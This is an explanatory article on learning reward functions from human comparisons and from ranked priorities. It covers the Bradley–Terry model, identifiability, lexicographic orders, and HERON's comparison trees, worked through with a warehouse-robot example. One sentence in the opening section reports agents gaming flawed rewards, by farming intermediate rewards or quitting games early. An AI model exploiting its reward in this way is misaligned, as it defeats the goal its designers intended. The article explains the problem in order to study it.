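# Learning reward functions from ranked and prioritised preference feedback in reinforcement learning

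## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A trajectory is the record of the states it passed through and the actions it took, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards,

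$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 1$ all steps count alike). Training changes the policy so that the average return rises. Nothing else steers the agent, so a flaw in the reward becomes a flaw in the behaviour.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pieces of the agent's behaviour instead of writing a reward function themselves, and a program searches for one that agrees with their answers.

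### Why not write the reward by hand

For example, the operator of a warehouse robot that carries parcels wants it first to avoid collisions, then to deliver parcels, and then to save energy. Four runs of the robot went as follows.

| Run | Collisions | Parcels delivered | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 70 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 30 |

By the operator's priorities, B is the best run, followed by D and then A, which has as many parcels as D but used more energy. C comes last because of its collision. The usual way to express this as a reward is a weighted sum. If each parcel adds 2 points, each unit of energy subtracts 0.1 and a collision subtracts 12, the runs are in the right order, with scores of 11 for B, 9 for D, 8 for A and 6 for C. But a collision penalty of 8 would put C second, and a penalty below 7 would put it first. The operator's priorities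 don't specify these numbers, so the engineer has to find them by trial and error.

Real systems have more signals to combine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward for traffic lights with six. It subtracts half a point each for queue length, waiting time and delay, a quarter of a point for emergency stops and one point for every change of the lights, and adds one point for every vehicle that gets through. Such signals have different scales and are correlated, so an engineer has to tune several weights at once. Mistakes in the reward can do harm because the agent exploits them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes cases of agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid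 negative rewards.

A program can infer a reward from a person's demonstration of a task, but only if the person can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A person also cannot score every action when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Comparing two short clips is much less work. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments in which people made relative judgements more easily and with less variance than absolute ones, partly because they did not have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

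### The loop of 2017

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled it up by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and by applying it to far more complex tasks than anyone had taught this way before. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software cuts its trajectories into segments of one to two seconds.
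2. A person watches two segments side by side and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. A program fits the reward model, a neural network that scores each step, to all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the model predicts, and the new policy supplies the next segments.

The steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for a person to answer. To choose which pairs to show, the software trains several reward models on different samples of the answers and picks the pairs the models disagree on most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

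"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested this method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one computed from the true reward. The evidence from human comparisons is limited, since each robotics curve comes from a single run and an author did the comparing on two of the tasks. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A more convincing test was a task with no existing reward function, in which a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made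 in less than an hour.

An experiment in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" shows why comparisons need to be collected throughout training. When they were all collected at the start, the policy soon reached situations they did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score them, which led to very long rallies.

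The same scheme later became the standard way to tune language models. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) recounts, developers first train the model on good examples, then fit a reward model to comparisons of its responses, then train the model against that reward model; newer methods, beginning with Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Robotics researchers still use the original scheme. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, changes which pairs people see and how the robot explores, and reports results on six simulated manipulation tasks and four real ones.

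### From answers to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a link between scores and answers. People contradict themselves, especially when two runs are about equally good, so the link has to be a probability. Nearly everyone uses the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)]\big)}.$$

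The left side is the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. At a difference of 0 the probability is 50%, at 1 it is 73%, at 2 it is 88%, and at 5 it is above 99%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. If a person perceives each score with a random error and picks whichever seems higher, and the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

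The program then looks for the reward under which the observed answers are most probable. In practice it minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\, \tau_l)} \log P(\tau_w \succ \tau_l),$$

where $\tau_w$ is the item that the person preferred and $\tau_l$ the other. Say the model currently scores run B at 2 and run A at 1. If the operator prefers B, the pair adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss; if she prefers A, it adds 1.31. The correction that follows is proportional to one minus the probability of the answer she gave, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with a wide gap hardly move it any more.

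The operator judges whole clips and never says which step made the difference, but the reward model scores single steps. The model has to infer which steps mattered from many clips that share similar steps. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result by comparing single frames.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* makes two refinements to the loss. When a person calls two segments equal, each order gets half the weight, so the loss is lowest when the segments' scores are the same. The paper also treats one answer in ten as random, which changes the predicted probability of the person's choice from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits the loss from a mistaken answer on an obvious pair to at most $-\ln 0.05$, about 3, whereas the plain formula has no upper limit.

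The model's weak point is its assumption that every trajectory has one score. It therefore cannot represent the cyclic preferences people sometimes have, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. According to Raheja and Pochhi, such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. This applies to a person who judges a robot by collisions, parcels and energy.

### What comparisons leave open

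Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every run changes none of the differences between scores, and therefore none of the probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same for choices among any number of options, because the constant becomes a common factor in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

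When a reward is learned for each step, the length of the clips affects what comparisons can reveal. If all clips last 50 steps, adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 50 to every clip's total, so comparisons cannot detect the change. Comparing a 50-step clip with a 60-step clip can reveal it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that comparisons between fragments of all lengths, including the empty fragment with its return of 0, determine the reward exactly for every transition that can occur. Their proof assumes unlimited data and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a known level of noise. Comparisons between complete trajectories from the start determine the reward less fully. They cannot detect an addition to each step's reward equal to the discounted change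 in a function of the state, if that function has the same value in all starting states. The function's intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed.

The zero point does not matter when all runs have the same length. But if the warehouse robot ends its run by docking, adding 1 to the reward at each step encourages it to stay out, and subtracting 1 encourages it to dock early. Practitioners therefore set the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a constant spread. Bewley and colleagues set either the lowest or the highest estimated return to 0, so that all returns have the same sign.

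Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, unless one knows how noisy the answers are. Many papers multiply the difference in the formula by a factor $\beta$, which is high for a person who answers consistently and low for one who answers erratically. A difference of 1 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 0.5 with $\beta = 2$ both give a 73% chance of preferring the option with the higher reward, so no number of answers can distinguish them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward that the researcher already has. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the scale by requiring the weights on the reward's components to add up to one. The noise level can then be determined from the data, provided that the comparisons vary enough.

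A person who never errs reveals less about the reward than one whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that model the error rate depends on how far apart two runs' scores are, so the gap can be inferred from the errors, while error-free comparisons give only the order. Skalse and colleagues show that the order alone never determines the reward's scale, and in some environments it leaves much more undetermined. This matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can take a quiet route, which always gives a run like D, or a short cut, which gives B half the time and C the other half. If B scores 3, D scores 2 and C scores 0, the quiet route is better, because it scores 2 and the short cut scores 1.5 on average. If D scores 1 instead, the short cut is better, although the order of the three runs has not changed.

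Labels produced by a fixed rule contain no such errors. If a reward model can fit them all, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the scores grow. For example, multiplying every score by ten cuts the loss on a pair with a gap of 1 from 0.31 to 0.00005. The size of the scores then depends on when the engineer stops training, or on how strongly the training penalises large network weights, and indicates little about how much better one run is than another.

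Inattention can also make it impossible to identify the reward from human answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who look at some pairs more carefully than others and lean towards a default answer when they do not look. If both attention and defaults can vary between pairs, any reward function can fit the data perfectly with a suitable set of defaults. Collecting more answers of the same kind or using a larger network does not help.

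How much this freedom matters depends on how the reward is used. Doubling all rewards, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore tests a preference model by whether unlimited answers are enough to recover a reward that leads to equivalent behaviour, even if it is not the exact reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues' summary, the paper presents three cases in which choices based on return fail this test, and proposes scoring a segment by its regret instead, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret does identify the reward, but computing it requires the optimal policy, which is what reward learning is meant to help find.

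### Pairs, rankings and priorities

The 2017 loop uses single pairs, and an answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*. Their software library also accepts "about equal", the best of several, and full rankings. An operator who compares every pair among four runs gives six answers.

She can also rank the four runs at once. The ranking B, D, A, C gives her preference in all six pairs, and the Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to such rankings. Ranking requires her to keep more in mind, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe this heavier mental load as the trade-off for the extra information.

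Finally, instead of ranking runs, the operator can state that collisions matter most, then parcels, then energy. Bukharin and colleagues built their method HERON on this kind of feedback. An expert ranks the measured signals by importance once, and a program then compares any two trajectories using a comparison tree that checks the signals in that order. The reward model trains on the resulting labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss as before. The program can label more runs, such as a fifth run of the robot, without asking the operator again. However, the labels don't reflect anything that the signals don't measure. If a robot blocks an aisle for ten minutes without touching anything, it has zero collisions, and only a person watching the clip would mark it down.

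The program also applies her priorities exactly as stated. They form a lexicographic order, in which a later criterion counts only if the earlier ones tie. Run C therefore ranks below run A despite delivering twice as many parcels, because no number of parcels makes up for a collision.

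## Deciding whether the priorities are strict

An operator who ranks avoiding collisions above delivering parcels may mean that no number of deliveries could make up for a collision, or only that it would take a great many. The engineer has to find out which before writing a rule for comparing runs, because a program will apply the rule to cases the operator never thought about.

### Four ways to combine criteria

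The criteria $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_k$ are ordered from most to least important, and a higher value of each is better. For the robot, $f_1$ is minus the number of collisions, $f_2$ is the number of parcels and $f_3$ is minus the energy used.

A weighted sum gives run $x$ the score $w_1 f_1(x) + \dots + w_k f_k(x)$. Whatever the weights, a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

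A strict lexicographic order, the rule behind the operator's own ranking, places $x$ above $y$ if $x$ is better on the first criterion where they differ.

A lexicographic order with thresholds treats small differences as ties. It ranks run $x$ above run $y$ if $f_i(x) - f_i(y)$ is larger than the threshold $\varepsilon_i$ for some criterion $i$, and the two runs tie on every more important criterion.

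A constrained objective maximises one criterion and sets limits on others, for example "as many parcels as possible with no collisions". Once a run meets a limit, doing even better on that criterion does not count in its favour.

These rules rank the robot's four runs differently.

| Rule | Setting | Order of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Parcels, minus 5 per collision, minus 0.1 per unit of energy | D, then A and B level, then C |
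| Strict lexicographic order | Collisions, then parcels, then energy | B, D, A, C |
| Lexicographic order with thresholds | The same, but a difference of up to 3 parcels is a tie | D, A, B, C |
| Objective under constraints | Most parcels with no collisions | B, then A and D level; C breaks the limit |

The weighted sum gives A and B 2 points each, C 1 point and D 3 points. D beats B because B's three extra parcels took 40 more units of energy, which lost it 4 points. C is last, as the operator wants, but by only 1 point. If it had delivered 15 parcels instead of 12, it would have scored 4 and come first, while the strict order would still have put it last. A collision penalty of 10 would put it last again, but a similar run that delivered 20 parcels would not be last.

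Thresholds have a different drawback: they can make preferences cyclic. Suppose the threshold is 2 parcels, and three runs without collisions deliver 6, 8 and 10 parcels using 30, 45 and 60 units of energy. The run with 6 parcels beats the run with 8, because they tie on parcels and it used less energy. The run with 8 beats the run with 10 for the same reason. But the run with 10 beats the run with 6, because the difference of 4 parcels exceeds the threshold. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, construct such a cycle from the pairs (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with both thresholds at 1. A single score cannot represent a cycle, and they show that it still cannot when it has its own threshold. If $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, each by more than the threshold, then $x$ beats $z$ by more than twice the threshold.

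### When weights can reproduce a strict order

Scores can reproduce any ranking of a finite list of runs. For example, the operator could give 4 points to B, 3 to D, 2 to A and 1 to C. A reward function must also score runs that nobody has seen yet.

Sometimes fixed weights can manage this. Suppose there are three criteria, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and the weights are 100, 10 and 1. The score is then just the three-digit number that the criteria spell out, and comparing two such numbers is the same as comparing their digits from left to right. A score of 500 beats 499, although 499 has the highest possible second and third digits. In general, weights reproduce a strict order if, at every level $i$,

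$$w_i\,\delta_i > \sum_{j>i} w_j\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the smallest difference above zero that can occur on criterion $i$ and $\Delta_j$ is the largest that can occur on criterion $j$. The smallest step on a criterion must be worth more than everything below it together.

If the robot can deliver at most 20 parcels and use at most 100 units of energy, and each unit of energy has a weight of 1, then a parcel needs a weight above 100. If a parcel's weight is 101, a collision needs a weight above 20 × 101 + 100 = 2,120. These weights are correct but awkward to learn from. If the reward model wrongly counts a hundredth of a collision in a run, its error is about 21 points, which is more than the 10 points gained by saving 10 units of energy.

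As the smallest step shrinks, the weight has to grow. If a criterion can take any real value, it has no smallest step, and no weight is large enough. A more complicated formula doesn't help, because no real-valued function on pairs of real numbers preserves the lexicographic order. To prove this, suppose there were such a function $U$.

1. For every $x$, the pair $(x, 1)$ beats $(x, 0)$, so $U(x,1)$ is greater than $U(x,0)$ and there is a gap between them on the number line.
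2. If $z$ is greater than $x$, the pair $(z, 0)$ beats $(x, 1)$, so the gap for $z$ lies entirely above the gap for $x$.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each value of $x$ has a fraction of its own.
4. There are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Hüyük and colleagues add that, for every $k$, a lexicographic order of $k$ reward functions cannot represent a strict order over $k+1$ real-valued criteria.

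The proof rules out less in practice than it seems to, because a computer stores only finitely many values. Even a measurement with six decimal places has a smallest step. But a step that small requires enormous weights, and these multiply from one priority level to the next.

### What chance adds

The digit method looks safe for the robot's top criterion when the engineer compares finished runs, because collisions are counted in whole numbers. The difficulty returns when the engineer compares policies, because each policy has a probability of collision, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

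Suppose the top criterion is whether a task succeeds, and the lower criteria together contribute between 0 and 10 points. One policy's probability of success is 0.01 higher than another's, but it scores 0 on the lower criteria while the other scores 10. The first policy ranks higher only if 0.01 times the weight on success exceeds 10, so the weight must be above 1,000. If the gain in probability is only 0.001, the weight must be above 10,000. No finite weight can guarantee that the policy with the higher success rate always ranks first, because the gain in probability can be arbitrarily small.

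A finite weight can still work for a single known environment. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, it has finitely many deterministic policies. Their success rates therefore have a smallest nonzero difference, and a weight chosen for that difference works. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise accept that a simpler, single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. However, the same weight may not work after the warehouse layout changes.

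Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a task with several objectives to be expressible as a single reward that depends only on the current step. They find that most tasks with several objectives do not meet these conditions.

Economists have long used strict priorities to describe how people who fear ruin choose between uncertain outcomes. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe an investor who first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth among investments for which that probability is the same. A related rule first maximises the probability of reaching a desired level of wealth. This could explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

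### The continuity axiom, and choice without it

In expected utility theory, a person chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built the theory on four axioms, and the investor's preferences violate one of them.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, then she likes $p$ at least as much as $r$.
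3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.
4. Continuity: if she ranks $p$ above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, there is some probability $\alpha$ at which she is indifferent between $q$ and a gamble that gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise.

A person satisfies all four if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine these numbers except for their zero point and scale.

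*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes continuity as requiring a break-even point. The robot's operator ranks run B above run D, and run D above run C, which has the collision. Continuity requires some probability of a collision at which she would be indifferent between D for certain and a gamble on B or C. If her priorities are strict, no such probability exists. At zero she prefers the gamble, because it always gives B, and at any probability above zero, even one in a billion, she prefers D.

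In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if one drops the continuity axiom of expected utility theory and keeps the others, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. To compare two lotteries, the person takes the expected value at each level and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. So a lexicographic order is the only alternative to a single utility that the other axioms allow.

Hausner's theorem does not determine the number of levels. According to Blume and colleagues, $n$ possible outcomes never need more than $n-1$ levels, but with infinitely many outcomes, keeping the number finite requires an extra axiom. They also report the complaint that theorists adopted continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. The argument for continuity is the old idea in economics that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another.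 An operator who runs a warehouse knowing that its machines occasionally hit things has apparently accepted such a trade.

A constraint on an average breaks more of the axioms than a strict order does. Bowling and colleagues prove this with a small example. The robot's runs can illustrate the same argument if the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most half a collision per run.

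- Tossing a coin between runs B and C gives 10.5 parcels and half a collision on average, which is just within the limit. Always doing C gives a whole collision, which is not. The coin toss is therefore better than C.
- Now replace half of each option with run B. The coin toss becomes a quarter C and three quarters B, with 9.75 parcels on average. The option of always doing C becomes half C and half B, which meets the limit and gives 10.5 parcels, so it is now the better one.

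The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Continuity fails too. The coin toss is better than always doing B, but adding any extra share of C to it breaks the limit and makes it worse than B, so no mixture of the coin toss and C is exactly as good as B.

This applies to limits on averages. A limit on each run is compatible with a lexicographic order, because the person can rank the probability of meeting the limit first and everything else second. Blume and colleagues note that this kind of order can represent any preference about whether a constraint is met.

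### The 2025 framework for sequences of decisions

Expected utility theory concerns final outcomes, whereas a reinforcement learning agent collects rewards step by step. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theory to this setting, in a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They treat a run as a sequence of events and add an axiom called memorylessness: what has already happened does not change which future the person prefers, except that some events end the run and make the future irrelevant. With Hausner's axioms, this gives every event $e$ a list of rewards $r(e)$, one per level, and the value of a run follows the rule

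$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the rest of the run after $e$, and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that acts as the discount factor. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so a lower level can never influence a higher one. They call a decision problem with such rewards a lexicographic Markov decision process.

Their condition for when single rewards fail, which they call Safety First, concerns one outcome $o^\dagger$ that the person regards as critically unsafe. For any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

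$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q.$$

Adding any risk of $o^\dagger$ to even the best safe lottery makes it worse than the worst safe lottery. If the person also strictly prefers one safe outcome to another, continuity fails and no single utility function can represent her preferences. If her preferences among safe outcomes are continuous, two levels are enough. She compares lotteries first by the probability of staying safe and, if that is equal, by the expected utility of the safe outcomes.

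A diagram in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows an agent with four steps left. In one starting state, moving right offers a high reward but is riskier, so the best policy goes left. In another, both directions are equally risky, so the best policy goes right for the reward. The agent needs two quantities, the probability of safety and the expected reward, to choose correctly in both states.

Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved a close counterpart for outcomes that are incomparably good. In his theorem, preferences are continuous among ordinary outcomes, and even the slightest chance of a higher outcome is preferred to any ordinary lottery. His examples are winning a war and Pascal's wager. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore mainly add the step-by-step form.

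They also prove that the best policies in a lexicographic decision process resemble those in an ordinary one. If there are finitely many states and actions, and future rewards are discounted at every level, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. With constraints on averages, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts and may have to randomise. In the example above, the robot does best by tossing a coin between B and C. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which holds in lexicographic processes but not in constrained ones.

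The framework fits the warehouse robot imperfectly. In the two-level version, all unsafe outcomes are equally bad and end the run, so it cannot rank two collisions as worse than one. The theorem about best policies does not directly cover this version, because the theorem assumes discounting at every level and the two-level version does not discount the probability of safety. The version with more levels is supposed to guarantee that their number is finite, but it covers runs of any length, of which there are infinitely many. According to Blume and colleagues' account, that guarantee would need an additional axiom.

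### How people choose

Hüyük and colleagues cite six studies, published between 1975 and 2007, as evidence that people use lexicographic reasoning. One concerns choices between equally valued alternatives, and another concerns how people avoid trade-offs under mental load. A simple rule saves effort in both situations, so these two studies don't establish that people would refuse every trade-off if they had time to think. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, observed that a growing number of options and criteria can quickly overwhelm a decision-maker. He surveyed lexicographic rules alongside weighted sums and other methods, and concluded that a combination is often more workable than any one of them.

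Hüyük and colleagues examined which of 4,070 patients on the United States liver transplant waiting list received each of 3,942 donated livers in 2019. For each possible match, they estimated the patient's need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the benefit, measured as the days of life the transplant would add. They then fitted both a single weighted sum and LORI, their method for inferring ordered criteria from choices.

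In the weighted sum, about 1.6 days of extra benefit make up for each day of difference in need, however large the difference. The ordered model trades benefit against need at a nearly constant rate when the difference in need is below 60 days. Above 65 days, practically no amount of extra benefit makes up for the difference.

The allocation system explains much of this pattern. It offers each liver based on a score of how sick the patients are, and clinicians may then decline the offer to wait for a more beneficial one. The priorities come from this two-stage procedure, so we can't infer from them how a single doctor would weigh the same patients. The model also has a threshold of about two months, so even here the order is not strict in the sense of Hausner's theory.

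### When the lower criteria stop counting

If runs tie on each criterion one time in ten, the third criterion of a strict order decides at most one comparison in a hundred. Hüyük and colleagues see this as an advantage when fitting such a model, since a few criteria will usually be enough. For an operator who cares about energy, it is an objection to using a strict order. If she measured parcels by weight to the nearest gram, hardly any two runs would tie on weight, and energy would almost never affect the ranking.

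The effect of strict priorities depends on how coarse the higher-priority criteria are. If the top criterion is the number of collisions, lower criteria still decide many comparisons, because most runs have no collisions. Treating differences below a threshold as ties lets the lower criteria decide more often, but it can create cycles in the preferences.

The objection is more serious when the strict order applies to probabilities. If every trip carries some risk of a collision and avoiding collisions has strict priority, a robot that never leaves its dock ranks above one that delivers parcels, no matter how many it delivers. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where one cannot trade the goals against each other, and concede that such cases may be less common in practice.

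Methods that compare finished runs, such as HERON, partly avoid this. The docked robot ties on collisions with every working robot that hit nothing, then loses to it on parcels. But HERON trains a single reward on its comparisons, which brings back a break-even point. With the earlier scores of 3 for B, 2 for D and 0 for C, the trained robot will gamble on B rather than take D whenever the chance of ending up with C is below one in three, a threshold the operator never chose.

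### Questions for choosing a rule

An engineer can find out which rule fits by asking the operator about specific cases.

1. Would any number of extra parcels make up for one more collision? It helps to try figures such as 15, 50 and 500. If she names a number, her priorities are not strict, and her answer gives a starting value for the weight in a weighted sum.
2. Would she accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of a collision in exchange for one more parcel on every run? If she says yes here after refusing every number above, she has a large but finite weight in mind, or a limit on risk.
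3. Does a regulation or contract already set a limit? If so, a constraint is the natural choice, but she must say whether it applies to every run or to the average. She also has to decide what should happen if no policy can meet it. A strict order still picks the least bad policy in that case, and a constraint alone picks none.
4. How often do two runs tie on the most important criteria? If they rarely do, and the lower criteria matter to her, she needs thresholds. The engineer should then look for cycles by comparing runs in groups of three.
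5. Do the criteria move in known steps between known limits, and will the robot's surroundings stay the same? Then weights can reproduce even a strict order, and ordinary reinforcement learning will do. If not, the engineer has to keep the criteria separate during training and use an algorithm made for lexicographic or constrained objectives.

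## Turning ordered signals into comparisons with a decision tree

Once the operator has put her signals in order, HERON can compare the robot's runs using a lexicographic order with thresholds. Bukharin, Li and colleagues first described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback* (2023), and Bukharin and colleagues published a revised version under a new title at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

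### From signals to labels

1. The agent acts under some initial policy, and the program records its trajectories. The initial policy can imitate an expert, come from training on a handwritten reward, or act at random.
2. The program adds up each signal over each trajectory. If $z_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the value of signal $i$ at step $t$, the total is $f_i(\tau) = \sum_t z_i(s_t, a_t)$. Signals where less is better, such as collisions, get a minus sign.
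3. An expert orders the signals from most to least important.
4. The engineer sets a threshold $\varepsilon_i$ for each priority level. (Bukharin and colleagues call it a margin.)
5. The program takes two trajectories and compares them on the first signal. If the difference is larger than the threshold, the better one wins and the comparison stops. Otherwise the program moves to the next signal.
6. If the program reaches the end of the list without finding a large enough difference, it discards the pair.

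In a formula, the level that settles a pair is the first one where the difference exceeds the threshold,

$$\ell = \min\{\, i : |f_i(\tau_1) - f_i(\tau_2)| > \varepsilon_i \,\},$$

and $\tau_1$ wins if $f_\ell(\tau_1) > f_\ell(\tau_2)$. If no such level exists, the pair has no label.

The reward model then trains on the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is necessary because the comparison tree only picks the better of two trajectories, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for every step.

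Discarding ties differs from the 2017 loop, where an answer of "equal" moved the two scores closer together. Bukharin and colleagues found that including ties made a negligible difference to training.

If all thresholds are 0, the tree applies a strict priority order. Giving higher-priority signals much larger weights can sometimes reproduce this order. *SPA* (2025) uses this approach for language models, ranking harmlessness above helpfulness. It proves, under its assumptions, that a large enough weight on harmlessness reproduces the strict order.

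### The robot's runs, pair by pair

Suppose the warehouse operator sets thresholds of 0 collisions, 1 parcel and 5 units of energy. The four runs from before give six pairs.

| Pair | Collisions | Parcels | Energy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | tie | B by 3 | | B |
| A and C | A by 1 | | | A |
| A and D | tie | tie | D by 10 | D |
| B and C | B by 1 | | | B |
| B and D | tie | B by 3 | | B |
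| C and D | D by 1 | | | D |

Collisions settle three pairs, parcels two and energy one. The winners agree with the operator's own ranking of B, D, A, C.

A fifth run, E, has no collisions, 7 parcels and 43 units of energy. It beats C on collisions and loses to B on parcels, where the difference of 2 is above the threshold. E has one more parcel than D, which counts as a tie, so it loses to D on energy. E ties with A on all three signals, because it has only one more parcel and uses only three more units of energy. The program discards that pair, so the reward model learns how A and E compare only through their results against other runs.

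The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs. Five runs give 10 pairs, and a thousand runs give 499,500. A computer can label all of these very quickly, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers per Atari game. But the 499,500 labels carry far less information than the same number of independent judgements would, because they all follow from three measured totals per run, one ordering and three thresholds.

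### Choosing the thresholds

The operator could choose the thresholds herself, as above, but in their experiments Bukharin and colleagues set each one to the standard deviation of its signal over the collected trajectories. The standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average. For the first four runs, it is about 0.4 collisions, 2.5 parcels and 16 units of energy. With these thresholds, five of the six pairs keep their winners. The 10-unit energy difference between A and D now counts as a tie, so the program discards that pair and energy plays no part in the training.

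With a threshold of this kind, the labels don't depend on the units. If the engineer measures energy in joules instead of watt-hours, every value and the threshold become 3,600 times larger, so the labels stay the same. With a weighted sum, she would have to change the weight on energy to keep the same labels.

How many pairs does each level settle under this rule? There is a simple answer if the signals are independent of each other and follow the normal distribution. The difference between two independent values has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that of a single value. The chance that it exceeds one standard deviation of the signal is therefore

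$$p = P\big(|Z| > 1/\sqrt{2}\big) \approx 0.48,$$

where $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. Level 1 settles 48% of pairs. Level 2 settles 48% of the remaining 52%, which is 25% of the total, and level 3 settles 13%. In general, level $i$ settles a share of $p(1-p)^{i-1}$. The same calculation for other thresholds, with six signals, gives the following shares.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 to 6 | Discarded |
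|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 48% | 25% | 13% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 11% | 24% | 36% |

For traffic lights, however, Bukharin and colleagues report that each level of the tree settled a relatively similar share of the pairs, so the signals there can't have been independent and normal. If six levels settled exactly equal shares, the first would settle only one pair in six.

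A signal with a few extreme values can produce such a low share. Suppose nine segments in ten have a queue of between 0 and 10 cars, and the tenth has a jam of 100. The jams push the standard deviation up to about 29. All the ordinary segments then tie with one another, and level 1 only separates jammed segments from ordinary ones, which settles 18% of pairs.

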